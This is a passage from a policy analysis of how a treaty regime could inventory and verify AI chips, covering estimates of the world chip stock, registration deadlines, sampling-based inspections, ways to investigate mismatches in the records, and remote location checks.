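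| Size of run | H100e to finish in 6 months | In 1 year | In 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (MIRI's limit) | 63 | 32 | 16 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (EU threshold) | 630 | 320 | 160 |
| 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (largest known as of mid-2026) | 32,000 | 16,000 | 7,900 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 63,000 | 32,000 | 16,000 |

The assumed speed is optimistic, especially for chips spread over several sites. At 16-bit precision and the 40% of peak that Dean assumes, the number of chips rises from 32 to about 80. The choice of training run matters much more, changing the number a thousandfold between the top and bottom rows.

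Any estimate of how long a hidden training run could last is partly a guess about when it would be detected. The result must also still matter to the run's owner when it finishes. MIRI points out that two years would be longer than any previous training run, but a government that expected a ban to last for decades might still think a run of that length worthwhile.

Whether the accounting is feasible depends on which significant quantity is used. Out of a world stock of 15 million H100e, 63,000 is about one part in 240, so the accountants could lose track of a few chips in every thousand without missing enough for a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP run. A significant quantity of 32 H100e is one part in 470,000, which is about 40 times stricter than the equivalent figure for American plutonium, and the Department of Energy has not met even the plutonium figure. The 225,000 H100e that Plan A's governments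 would fail to find equal three or four significant quantities of 63,000, or about 7,000 significant quantities of 32.

A regime could set its reporting threshold far below its significant quantity. Suppose the significant quantity is 63,000 H100e. If owners must register any cluster above 1,000 H100e, a violator could reach that quantity with 63 unregistered clusters. If the threshold is 16 H100e, the violator would need almost 4,000 clusters. Inspectors would still miss some small clusters, but they would not have to treat every missing server as an emergency.

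The formula covers only training. Anyone who stole a finished model from the sanctioned project could skip training and would need only enough chips to run the model, which for many models means a single server. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a model that would be dangerous in this way, because controls would then have to extend to everyone who runs models. An exclusive regime cannot do this, since its purpose is to train the most capable models. It would have to rely on the project's security, because no realistic inventory could account for every server.

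### Better algorithms shrink the number

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, and MIRI thinks the recent trend is much faster. Even at the slower rate, a significant quantity of 63,000 H100e would fall to about 2,300 in three years, 260 in five, and 29 in seven.

The decline might not be smooth. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the FLOP required by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors could plan for a steady decline but might get no warning of a sudden drop. In the extreme case, if a dangerous model took only 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to train, one H100 could train it in about 28 hours and counting chips would be pointless.

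This is why MIRI's treaty also restricts research on algorithms. An exclusive regime could forbid such research outside the project, but the project would keep finding better methods. If one of them leaked, undeclared chips would become more useful. After each leak, the regime would have to revise its significant quantity and might need to count some chips it had previously excluded.

### Four hard cases

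How many chips it takes to cross MIRI's limit depends heavily on the model. By Nvidia's specifications:

| Chip | H100e each | Number to exceed 16 H100e | Number to exceed 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (32 GB) | 0.13 | 127 | 41 |
| A100 (80 GB) | 0.32 | 51 | 17 |
| H20 (96 GB) | 0.15 | 107 | 14 |
| RTX 4090 gaming card (24 GB) | 0.33 | 48 | 54 |
| H100 (80 GB) | 1 | 17 | 17 |

Under the memory test, a university department with 41 old V100s or 17 old A100s would have to register them. Either set would take about 12 years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so neither is much of a danger alone. Registering them still makes sense because a buyer could collect old chips from a hundred universities, but inspectors could visit rarely.

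MIRI's definition makes no exception for a rack of inference-only chips, and it shouldn't, because developers also use inference to produce training data. Dean projects that this will take a fifth of the leading company's computing power in 2027. Such a rack needs a memory test as well as an arithmetic test. For example, 32 H20s, which are not limited to inference, come to only 5 H100e by arithmetic but have more than twice the permitted memory. Some inference chips have very little memory, so the arithmetic test matters more for them.

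A workstation with four RTX 4090s comes to about 1.3 H100e and one with four H100s comes to 4, so neither needs registering. Governments would only have to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above 1 H100e. But a film studio with 14 of the RTX 4090 workstations in one building would have 56 cards and be over both limits, even if the machines were never connected. The draft does not settle what happens if the 14 machines belong to 14 unrelated tenants. A sensible rule would count each owner's chips in a building together, and combine different owners' chips only if the chips were connected or under common control.

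A rule based on use would miss a thousand boxed H100s in a warehouse, since they draw no power and serve no customers. MIRI's draft counts them because they are in one place. It also treats broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, so an owner can't avoid having chips counted by calling them scrap. This is strict, but a thousand working H100s could perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP within 12 days of being plugged in and connected.

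## Estimating how many chips exist from production and sales

Once a regime has decided which chips to count, it needs to calculate how many should exist (the book inventory) by subtracting recorded removals from the number produced. Outsiders have to estimate production mostly from chip companies' revenue. Epoch AI's database of chip sales is the most complete public estimate. It adds up sales since 2022 and doesn't subtract retired chips, because Epoch AI expects retirements to make little difference while the stock is growing so fast.

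### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, separately from gaming cards and networking equipment. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors about which models are selling. It then divides each model's revenue by its average price to get the number of chips.

Epoch AI's figures for July to September 2025 are an example of the calculation. The B200 and B300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's Hopper generation.

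| Model | Revenue | Typical price | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $23.3 billion | $43,000 | 541,000 | 1,367,000 |
| B200 | $12.8 billion | $37,000 | 347,000 | 877,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $3.2 billion | $25,000 | 127,000 | 127,000 |
| H20 | $0.2 billion | $12,000 | 17,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | $39.5 billion | | 1,032,000 | 2,374,000 |

The total fits Nvidia's accounts, which show $111 billion of such revenue for the nine months to October 2025, or an average of $37 billion a quarter. The B300's share of Blackwell revenue in the table, 64%, is also close to the two-thirds or so that Nvidia reported for the quarter ending in October.

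The prices are less certain. Nvidia does not publish them, and Epoch AI puts the B300 between $38,000 and $49,000. The same $23.3 billion would buy 612,000 chips at the low price and 475,000 at the high one. For this one chip model in one quarter, the difference is about 350,000 H100e, more than five times the 63,000 needed for a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP training run in six months.

Nvidia has given outsiders one good chance to check these estimates. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October. Huang counted both of the large pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip, so the 6 million GPUs were 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

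The two totals, 7 million and 6.84 million, are 2% apart. But a Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the gap in computing capacity is about 7%, or nearly 900,000 H100e. A regime comparing two companies' records would have to check that both meant the same thing by "a chip", or it could double its Blackwell count by mistake.

### Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei

Google designs TPUs largely for its own data centers and does not disclose how many it has. It buys them through Broadcom, a chip company that handles the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Broadcom reports its total revenue from AI chips and networking. Epoch AI subtracts the revenue from networking and from other customers, and estimates that Google spent around $12 billion on TPUs in 2025.

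There is no list price to divide by, so Epoch AI works one out from the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, plus Broadcom's profit:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

At a 60% margin, a TPUv7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500. Epoch AI's median price estimate is $12,000. One research firm estimated $8,000, which would mean the same spending bought 50% more chips than at Epoch AI's median price.

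An estimate can depend more on the mix of chip models than on their price. In January 2026, Epoch AI concluded that Google switches to new TPU models faster than Epoch had assumed. The revision raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5%, but raised its estimate of their computing capacity by 36% (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026).

Amazon's Trainium chips were even harder to estimate. A subsidiary designs them and Amazon rents them out, so there are no chip sales to work from. Epoch AI first extrapolated from two large data centers that Amazon runs for Anthropic and estimated about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. In February 2026, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed". The two sites together had about a million, which was a sound minimum, but Epoch AI had greatly overestimated how many were elsewhere. Correcting this lowered its estimate of the world total by roughly 740,000 H100e.

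AMD reports its AI chip revenue together with revenue from ordinary server processors, so Epoch AI could only narrow the AI share of AMD's data center revenue to between 25% and 40% for April to June 2025. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on other analysts' estimates.

The database leaves out several smaller makers, including Intel, startups such as Cerebras, and the in-house chip programs of Meta and Microsoft. Epoch AI thinks they probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, partly on the reasonable assumption that people in the industry would be talking about any program as large as AMD's. Leaving them out is acceptable for studying the market, but it matters for an inventory, because 10% of the world's stock is around 2 million H100e.

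### The world total

Epoch AI published its first estimate, more than 15 million H100e, on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The estimate used Nvidia data only through October 2025. By May, with later data and several corrections, the estimate for chips sold by the end of 2025 had risen to about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

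The number of physical chips sold by then was also about 20 million, but only by coincidence. Millions of TPUs and older chips count for much less than one H100e each, and the Blackwells offset them by counting for more than one. With the higher total, Plan A's governments would fail to find 300,000 H100e of chips instead of 225,000.

Epoch AI fitted a trend to the capacity sold each quarter since 2022 and found that it grew 3.3 times a year, doubling about every seven months (90% confidence interval: six to eight). Since 2024, growth has been slower, at about 2.5 times a year, or a doubling every nine months. The slower rate is the better guide to the near future because the longer series includes 2023, when the release of ChatGPT set off a rush for H100s and Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales grew about sixfold.

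In the most recent figures, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. These were equivalent to 2 million H100e, double the capacity shipped the quarter before. Google's stock of TPUs at the end of 2025 came to almost 4 million. About 16 million H100e of all kinds had been sold by the end of September 2025. If that total grew 2.6 times in a year, at the same rate as the world's computing capacity, it would have reached around 42 million by the end of September 2026. This is only a rough extrapolation, but a regime that started counting chips today would probably have to account for about twice the stock that existed in December 2025.

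### Sold chips and running chips

Chips start running some time after they are sold. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running by then if the delay averages one quarter, and about 12 million if it averages two. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks. The full delay can be longer than the installation time, because Nvidia can book a sale when a server maker takes the chip, well before the final customer receives it.

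On December 31, 2025, chips totaling 4 to 8 million H100e were probably in server factories, warehouses, trucks and half-finished data centers. Inspectors who counted only running chips that day would have missed 20% to 40% of the total, even if nobody was hiding anything. A regime would need to set one cut-off date and require everyone holding chips on that date, including server makers and freight companies, to report them.

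A count based on sales can also miss finished chips that haven't been sold yet. At the end of 2025, Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia was probably holding them for Chinese customers until the US government approved the exports. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so a sales count would have missed about 700,000 H100e.

According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had begun shipping Rubin, its next generation of chips, but had recorded no revenue from them by July 2026. A book inventory therefore has to include the makers' unsold stock as well as their sales.

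### Who owns them and who uses them

Ownership has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

That leaves nearly a quarter of the stock, or almost 5 million H100e, with everyone else. This group includes xAI and some of the larger cloud companies, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts much of it under "Other", which it does not fully break down. This category is the hardest to inventory because nobody has published a list of whom to ask.

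Even the figures for the largest owners are partly guesswork. Nvidia has disclosed that about half of its data center revenue comes from the biggest cloud companies, but not how much comes from each. Epoch AI estimates each company's share using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. Sources can disagree widely. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 Hopper chips in 2024, while Meta had announced a plan to buy 340,000 and never confirmed whether it did. An official with the legal power to demand Meta's purchase records could settle the matter.

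Use is a separate question, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything they run. The medians for December 2025 in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) are:

| Developer | H100e used | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
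| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they used about 6 million H100e, less than a third of what had been sold. Adding these figures to the owners' totals would count some chips twice, because OpenAI's chips are already counted under Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies. Rental contracts would still be a useful check. If a cloud company declared 100,000 chips in a building and its customers were paying for 120,000, the difference would need to be explained.

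### The records a regime could demand

A government with authority over the companies would not have to infer chips from revenue. It could ask for the records that each firm keeps as a chip moves from factory to customer:

| Record | Who has it | Use to the accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts and yields | TSMC and other chip factories | Upper limit on how many processors the silicon could have produced |
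| Advanced packaging records | TSMC and other packaging firms | Number of processors that received their memory |
| HBM shipments | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Second upper limit, from different companies |
| Test logs | Test plants | Number of finished chips that worked |
| Serial numbers | Chip designers and board makers | Identity of each chip or board |
| Invoices | Dell, Supermicro and other server makers | The server each chip went into and its first buyer |
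| Warranty claims | Designers and server makers | Later location of a chip, and any replacement |

A factory cuts dozens of processors from each wafer, which is a disc of silicon. Some processors have defects, so the number of wafers gives only a maximum for the number of working chips. Packaging then joins each working processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). AI chips are easier to count at this stage because nearly all high-end ones go through one TSMC process, called CoWoS, while TSMC's wafers also become phone and laptop processors. The HBM supply also limits how many chips can be made, since each chip model uses a fixed number of HBM stacks.

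Invoices and warranty claims come later and are less complete. A server maker knows who its customer is, but that customer may be a reseller. A warranty claim shows where a particular chip was on a given date, but there is a claim only if the chip broke and the owner asked for a replacement. An owner trying to avoid detection would probably buy a spare instead.

Outsiders can approximate some of these records. Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from its 3-nanometer process, one of its most advanced, by an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer. This gives 400,000 wafers for the last quarter of 2025, compared with an estimate of 385,000 from SemiAnalysis, a research firm. Across the four quarters of 2025, Epoch AI's figures were 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's, possibly because its assumed price was too low. The estimates are close enough to be reassuring for a forecast, but too far apart to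 detect a diversion of a few percent.

Epoch AI then calculates how much silicon, packaging and memory the chips in its sales database would have needed, and compares this with the world's supply of each. A sales estimate that required more packaging than existed would be too high. The supply figures come from TSMC's and the memory makers' accounts and from industry reports, so they are at least partly independent of the chip designers' sales figures.

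With the companies' own ledgers, the same comparison could be exact. Suppose the test plants log 1,060,000 working chips of one model over its production run. The designer's books show 1,000,000 sold, 45,000 still in stock and 5,000 kept for its own laboratories. Then

1,060,000 − 1,000,000 − 45,000 − 5,000 = 10,000 unaccounted-for chips

A gap between production and sales would not show up in either ledger alone. Hiding it would require false records at two companies, usually in two countries, and a third set if the memory shipments also had to match. The check is much weaker if one ledger was copied from the other. The accountants should also compare batches rather than calendar quarters, because the silicon in a chip typically leaves the factory about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold.

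Factory records are essential for counting chips that a company designs for its own use. Sales ledgers would miss Amazon's Trainium chips, because Amazon never sells them, but TSMC's packaging records would include them. More companies are designing their own chips. Broadcom started shipping OpenAI's first custom chip in the third quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, and Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that volumes of custom chips for Meta are also increasing.

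Counting data centers provides a check that does not depend on any chip maker. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 its survey of large data centers covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. As with Trainium, the survey can establish only a minimum, because it does not measure computing power at sites it has not covered.

### What a 5% error means

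An estimate within 5% of the truth would be excellent by the standards of market research. On the stock at the end of 2025, it would leave an uncertainty of

20,000,000 × 0.05 = 1,000,000 H100e

This uncertainty is nearly as large as the computing power Anthropic was using at the time. It is 16 times the significant quantity of 63,000 H100e, and about 31,000 times the stricter quantity of 32 H100e implied by MIRI's training limit. To bring the uncertainty below 63,000 H100e, the accountants would need to estimate the stock to within 0.3%, or to within 0.15% if it has since grown to 42 million H100e.

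Outside estimates are far less precise than this. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for a particular chip and quarter extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Adding many figures together reduces the percentage error if their errors are independent. Sixteen equally large figures, each with a standard error of 20%, would give a total with a standard error of 5% (20% ÷ √16). But if all sixteen are off by 20% because they rely on the same mistaken price, the total is also off by 20%, as with the plutonium plant's badly calibrated scale.

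If the book inventory is a million chips too low, a million real chips could be missing without leaving a gap in the accounts. If it is a million too high, inspectors will spend years looking for chips that never existed, and governments may accuse each other of hiding them.

Legal access to company records would remove most of the errors in the current estimates. If Nvidia's ledger lists how many B300s it sold, nobody needs to guess their price. Nor would anyone need to guess Broadcom's profit margin, Google's mix of TPUs or the share of AMD's revenue that comes from AI chips. TSMC's customer list would identify the smaller designers that Epoch AI leaves out. Access would also make it easier to count minor products such as Nvidia's L40, a lower-grade data center chip that Epoch AI rounds down to zero for lack of information.

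Discarded chips and lost records would still leave gaps, especially for older models. Epoch AI's count starts only in 2022, after most V100s were sold. Chips in transit can appear in two companies' books or in neither. A dishonest employee at a test plant could log working chips as failures, and only inspecting the scrapped chips would reveal it. The count could not cover Huawei's factories unless China took part.

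Even a perfect total would not show where the chips are. The book inventory includes a smuggled H100 like any other chip, so only a physical check would reveal that it is missing from its recorded location.

Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the smaller owners. Suppose the five big American companies could account for their 14.2 million H100e to within 0.1%, while the records for the other 5.8 million were off by 5%. The first group would contribute an error of about 14,000 H100e and the second about 290,000. Auditing Google or Microsoft a second time would barely reduce the total error, so after the first pass inspectors should spend most of their time on the thousands of owners in the "Other" column.

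## Registering chips and checking the declarations

Even if officials know roughly how many chips should exist, they still have to get thousands of owners to report what they hold, and then check the reports. They would stop chips from moving, collect declarations, compare them with sales records, inspect chips, seal those they have checked, and investigate discrepancies.

### Freezing movement and taking declarations

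The freeze comes first because inspectors can't reliably count chips that keep moving. A company could show them 1,000 chips in one building on Monday and truck the same chips to another building by Thursday. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, domestic officials and foreign inspectors would go to the major data centers on the first day to keep anyone from removing chips. Governments would also have to give the treaty's technical body 14 days' notice of any transfer, even within one country, and wait for its approval, and inspectors could watch the move.

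Read literally, this rule covers ordinary repairs. If a site with 100,000 chips replaces 5% of them each year, about 14 chips a day would leave for a repair shop, and each would need two weeks' notice. The draft exempts only safety and security emergencies. A more workable rule would let the operator file one notice a month and keep faulty boards in a locked room until then.

Each government would submit its register of covered clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. For each cluster, the register lists the location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers "where available", and the connections between them, which help determine whether the chips could train a large model together. The draft's list omits the owner, the operator and the seller. Adding those three fields would take the person filling in the form a few minutes and could save an investigator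 days.

### Large clusters first

An appendix to the treaty gives a schedule for finding the clusters and putting them under monitoring. The last column is based on the same optimistic assumption about chip speed as the treaty's other estimates.

| Clusters above | Deadline | Time a cluster of that size needs for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 H100e | Day 10 | 12 days |
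| 100 H100e | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 H100e | Year 2 | 2 years |

The deadlines are close to the time needed to finish a prohibited training run only for the smallest clusters in each band. A cluster of 900 H100e could finish in 13 days, but the authorities would have until day 100 to find it. An exclusive regime aimed only at runs of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would have much more time, since the same cluster would need about 35 years.

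The schedule also conflicts with the treaty's main text, which gives governments 120 days to locate and register every covered cluster. Owners of any size must report from day one, so the later dates are probably meant to allow time to find owners who did not report. Still, a government could be in breach on day 121 because of a 20-chip cluster that the schedule allows two years to find. Negotiators would have to choose one of the two deadlines.

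Scher and colleagues expect the authorities to register most chips quickly but most clusters slowly, because they assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few clusters are enormous and most are tiny. In an invented example, each size of cluster is a tenth as large as the next size up and five times as common.

| Cluster size (H100e) | Number of clusters | Total H100e | Deadline | Share of clusters registered by then | Share of capacity registered by then |
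|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 50 | 10,000,000 | Day 1 | | |
| 20,000 | 250 | 5,000,000 | Day 1 | 0.8% | 77% |
| 2,000 | 1,250 | 2,500,000 | Day 10 | 4% | 90% |
| 200 | 6,250 | 1,250,000 | Day 100 | 20% | 97% |
| 20 | 31,250 | 625,000 | Year 2 | 100% | 100% |

After 100 days, the authorities in this example would have 97% of the capacity but only a fifth of the clusters. The remaining 3% is 625,000 H100e, about ten times the 63,000 needed for a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP run in six months. To reach 63,000 H100e, a violator would have to collect the chips from 3,150 of these small clusters, which would be hard to do quietly but perhaps possible over two years.

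A staged schedule also gives owners a reason to split clusters. The owner of 2,000 chips could divide them into 25 groups of 80 during the first week and move from the day 10 deadline to the year 2 deadline. The treaty forbids this, but the ban has little effect unless the freeze also applies to small owners from the first day.

### Why track chips instead of looking for data centers

Scher and Thiergart's method of locating chips once and then tracking them has a big advantage over searching for buildings. A search works best on sites that stand out. Scher and colleagues rate how useful each tool would be to a government looking for clusters inside its own borders:

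| Tool | 10,000 H100e or more | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | High | High | High | High |
| Sales and supply records | High | High | Some | Some |
| Inspections | High | High | High | Some |
| Interviews with builders, technicians and suppliers | High | High | High | Some |
| Satellite and aerial images | High | Some | None | None |
| Location tracking by firmware | None | None | Some | Some |

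These ratings are judgments rather than test results. For foreign inspectors, they put sales records in the top category at every size, including 16. This may be because foreign inspectors have fewer other tools, and because even a secret government project has probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. A government unwilling to hand over a full sales ledger could let the inspectors check a sample.

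Tracking also gives a clearer result than searching when something is wrong. If a search of a province finds no hidden data center, there may be none, or the searchers may have missed it. If Nvidia's ledger lists 5,000 chips sold to a company in that province and nobody can produce them, investigators know how many to look for and whom to ask first. Better distributed training methods would make tracking more attractive, because a violator could then use many small buildings instead of one large one. Tracking fails for chips that no available ledger covers.

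### Matching the register to the ledgers

Clerks with both lists can compare them by serial number before inspectors visit any sites. Most chips in large data centers should match immediately, because the cloud companies bought them in bulk and still have them.

Because the register covers only clusters above 16 H100e, comparing it with sellers' ledgers would not distinguish a hidden chip from one in a lawful eight-chip server. Both would appear in a ledger but not in the register. The regime could solve this by asking small owners for a short notice giving the serial number and address, without monitoring them, but the draft treaty does not include such a notice.

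### How many chips inspectors need to check

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip. If a share *m* of the declared chips is absent and the inspectors pick *n* serial numbers at random, the chance that they find at least one gap is

P = 1 − (1 − m)<sup>n</sup>

With 1% absent and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. Rearranging the formula gives the number of checks needed:

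n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − m)

| Share of declared chips absent | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of declared chips that are missing, and hardly at all on the total number of chips. About 300 checks are enough for a site with either 30,000 or 300,000 chips.

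Baker uses a version of this formula, with *m* as the number of chips needed for a serious violation divided by the number in the world. For a stock of 2.5 billion AI chips, far more than exist, inspectors would have to check 58,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a violation that takes 100,000 chips, and 580,000 a year for one that takes 10,000. Baker estimates that nuclear inspectors already examine around 140,000 items a year and also check 25,000 seals.

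The same calculation gives a much smaller number for the 20 million chips sold by the end of 2025, counting each as one H100e. If 63,000 were absent from their declared places, about 950 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 32 were absent, the same chance would require about 1.8 million checks. Sampling therefore requires few checks for a regime concerned with the largest training runs, but it is close to useless for enforcing MIRI's limit in full.

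These figures assume that inspectors draw at random from the whole stock. In practice they would visit only some sites. If all the missing chips came from one of 100 sites, inspectors who visited 20 would have at most a 20% chance of finding the gap, however many chips they checked at each. They would do better to visit every large site and check a few hundred chips at each than to check thousands at only a few sites.

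Innocent errors in the records also cause mismatches. If 1% of the records are wrong, 950 checks will turn up about ten harmless mismatches as well as, on average, the three caused by a diversion of 63,000 chips. Inspectors could investigate all 13. This would be much easier than trying to detect the diversion from an unusually high number of mismatches, which would take about 12,000 checks even if they knew the normal error rate exactly.

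If 300 checks find nothing wrong, the inspectors can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the declared chips are missing. At a site with 100,000 chips, nearly 1,000 could still be missing.

Sampling from the declaration cannot detect chips that were left off it. If a company has 12,000 chips and declares 10,000, the inspectors will draw their whole sample from the 10,000, and every check will pass. In the IAEA's terms, sampling tests the declaration's correctness but not its completeness.

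Inspectors could instead draw some of the serial numbers from the makers' ledgers. They would pick 300 at random from everything Nvidia shipped and require the last known holder to produce each chip or explain what happened to it. An undeclared H100 is as likely to be picked as any other chip, so this sample tests whether the declarations are complete for the chips in the ledger. It would also turn up many scrapped chips with no proof of destruction, and it would miss Huawei chips because Nvidia's ledger doesn't list them.

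### What happens at the site

In an appendix, Baker works out how inspectors might verify accounts of AI chips, mostly using methods borrowed from nuclear inspections. Baker offers this scheme as an example of what could work rather than as a recommendation.

To detect missing chips, inspectors choose serial numbers from the site's declared inventory, and the operator gives them access to those chips. The operator might claim that a missing chip was just shipped elsewhere. To prevent this, data centers and warehouses could be required to keep every chip for a minimum period before sending it on. Inspectors should also arrive with little or no warning and choose the serial numbers only once they are there, so that nobody can borrow the chosen chips from another site beforehand.

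A company might keep undeclared chips in a declared data center because the building already has power and cooling, and a legitimate reason to use them. To check for extra chips, inspectors count the chips in the server rooms and compare some of the serial numbers with the inventory. They also search rooms that are supposed to contain no chips, and compare the building with its plans to find any rooms they haven't seen. Meanwhile, colleagues watch the exits so that staff can't move chips out of a room before the inspectors reach it.

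The visits would interrupt some work. Baker's cost estimate assumes that examining one chip takes 100 chips out of use for a day. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would lose about 0.08% of its annual computing time to 300 checks. Owners may worry more about letting foreign inspectors near machines that hold customers' data.

After a check, inspectors can install seals and cameras, as they do at nuclear sites, but seals suit chips in storage better than chips in use. At the site that replaces 14 chips a day, technicians would have to break several seals daily. Inspectors would have less to check again if each server were sealed separately and technicians had to make repairs in front of a camera.

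Baker counts at least five layers of defense against anyone who tries to keep many chips at undeclared locations, and tentatively considers the whole system highly reliable. At least two of the layers are meant to catch chips as they leave a factory, a declared site or a truck, so they can't catch a chip that left in 2023. For existing chips, the regime would have to rely on the remaining layers, which are meant to find chips already stored or running at undeclared locations. These layers include tips from people who know about the chips.

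### Investigating mismatches

Most mismatches will have ordinary causes. A startup may have sold its servers to a broker, who resold them to six buyers and kept no records except the invoices. When a company goes bankrupt, a lender may take the machines and auction them after the staff who kept the inventory have left. In a lease, a finance company owns the chips, a cloud company runs them and a customer uses them, so the regime may get three declarations for the same chip, or none if each party assumes another has filed.

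Serial numbers can also be hard to match to an owner's records. Some owners have recorded only the server's serial number, not those of the eight GPUs inside it. When a warranty repair replaces a board, the old number disappears from the data center and the new one isn't on any invoice to that owner.

| Mismatch | Likely innocent cause | What a violator might have done |
|---|---|---|
| Sold, but nobody declares it | Scrapped, or in a small lawful server | Hidden it |
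| Declared by someone other than the recorded buyer | Resale, lease or bankruptcy | Bought through a front company |
| Declared twice | Owner and operator both reported it | Copied a genuine number onto another board |
| Declared, but in no ledger | Typing error or warranty replacement | Obtained it outside the recorded trade |

The pattern of mismatches is more informative than any single case. Mismatches scattered over thousands of owners are probably clerical, but if 5,000 come from one reseller in one quarter, investigators should start there. A 1% error rate would produce 200,000 cases, which would take about 180 investigators a year if each handled five a day. Many cases would share an invoice, though, and could be settled together.

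American export rules have begun to create records that would help. Under the November 2026 rule on rented chips, a careful supplier has to ask how big a data center is and who its customers are. The answers would connect chips to their users, which a list of serial numbers can't do. But the records start in late 2026, after the sale of most of the chips a regime would try to trace, and the threshold of about 758 H100e leaves out small sites.

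### Checking location from a distance

Inspectors would need to make fewer visits if they could confirm a chip's location remotely. In the simplest method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so

maximum distance ≈ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometers and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves very little, because congestion or a roundabout route could have delayed it. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key that nobody can copy, or another computer could answer in its place.

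According to Scher and colleagues, current AI chips include protected areas called secure enclaves, which new firmware (the built-in software that controls a chip) could use to verify location. The chips do not have such firmware yet, and their owners would have to install it. Owners can decline, because the chips keep working with the old version. The treaty would require location tracking in any update that improves performance or fixes a security flaw, which gives ordinary companies a reason to accept it. A group with a hidden cluster would do without the update. Scher and colleagues also doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand a determined government.

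They are optimistic that manufacturers and owners could retrofit better mechanisms within one to two years, "if chips are already being tracked". That condition limits how much retrofitting can help with a first inventory, because somebody has to find a chip before anyone can make its owner upgrade it. Remote checks are therefore mainly a way to avoid losing chips that are already registered.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the United States in May 2025, would require some form of location check for exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed it in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the bill, says that Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible,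 Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in saying that his bill is practical, but he is probably right about new chips, because timing a signed reply takes fairly ordinary engineering. His account does not establish whether Nvidia could do the same for the H100s it has already sold.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. By July, its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defense bill with two other export-control measures, a move that Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called a new escalation in the technology rivalry. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for chip bills that committee members want in the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for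 Defense Bill* (2026).

Even if it passes, the bill may do little about chips already in use. The version a House committee approved in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on chips exported or re-exported to a foreign country, or transferred within one. That wording would apparently exempt a chip that reached Malaysia in 2024 and stayed with its owner, as well as every chip that never left the United States.

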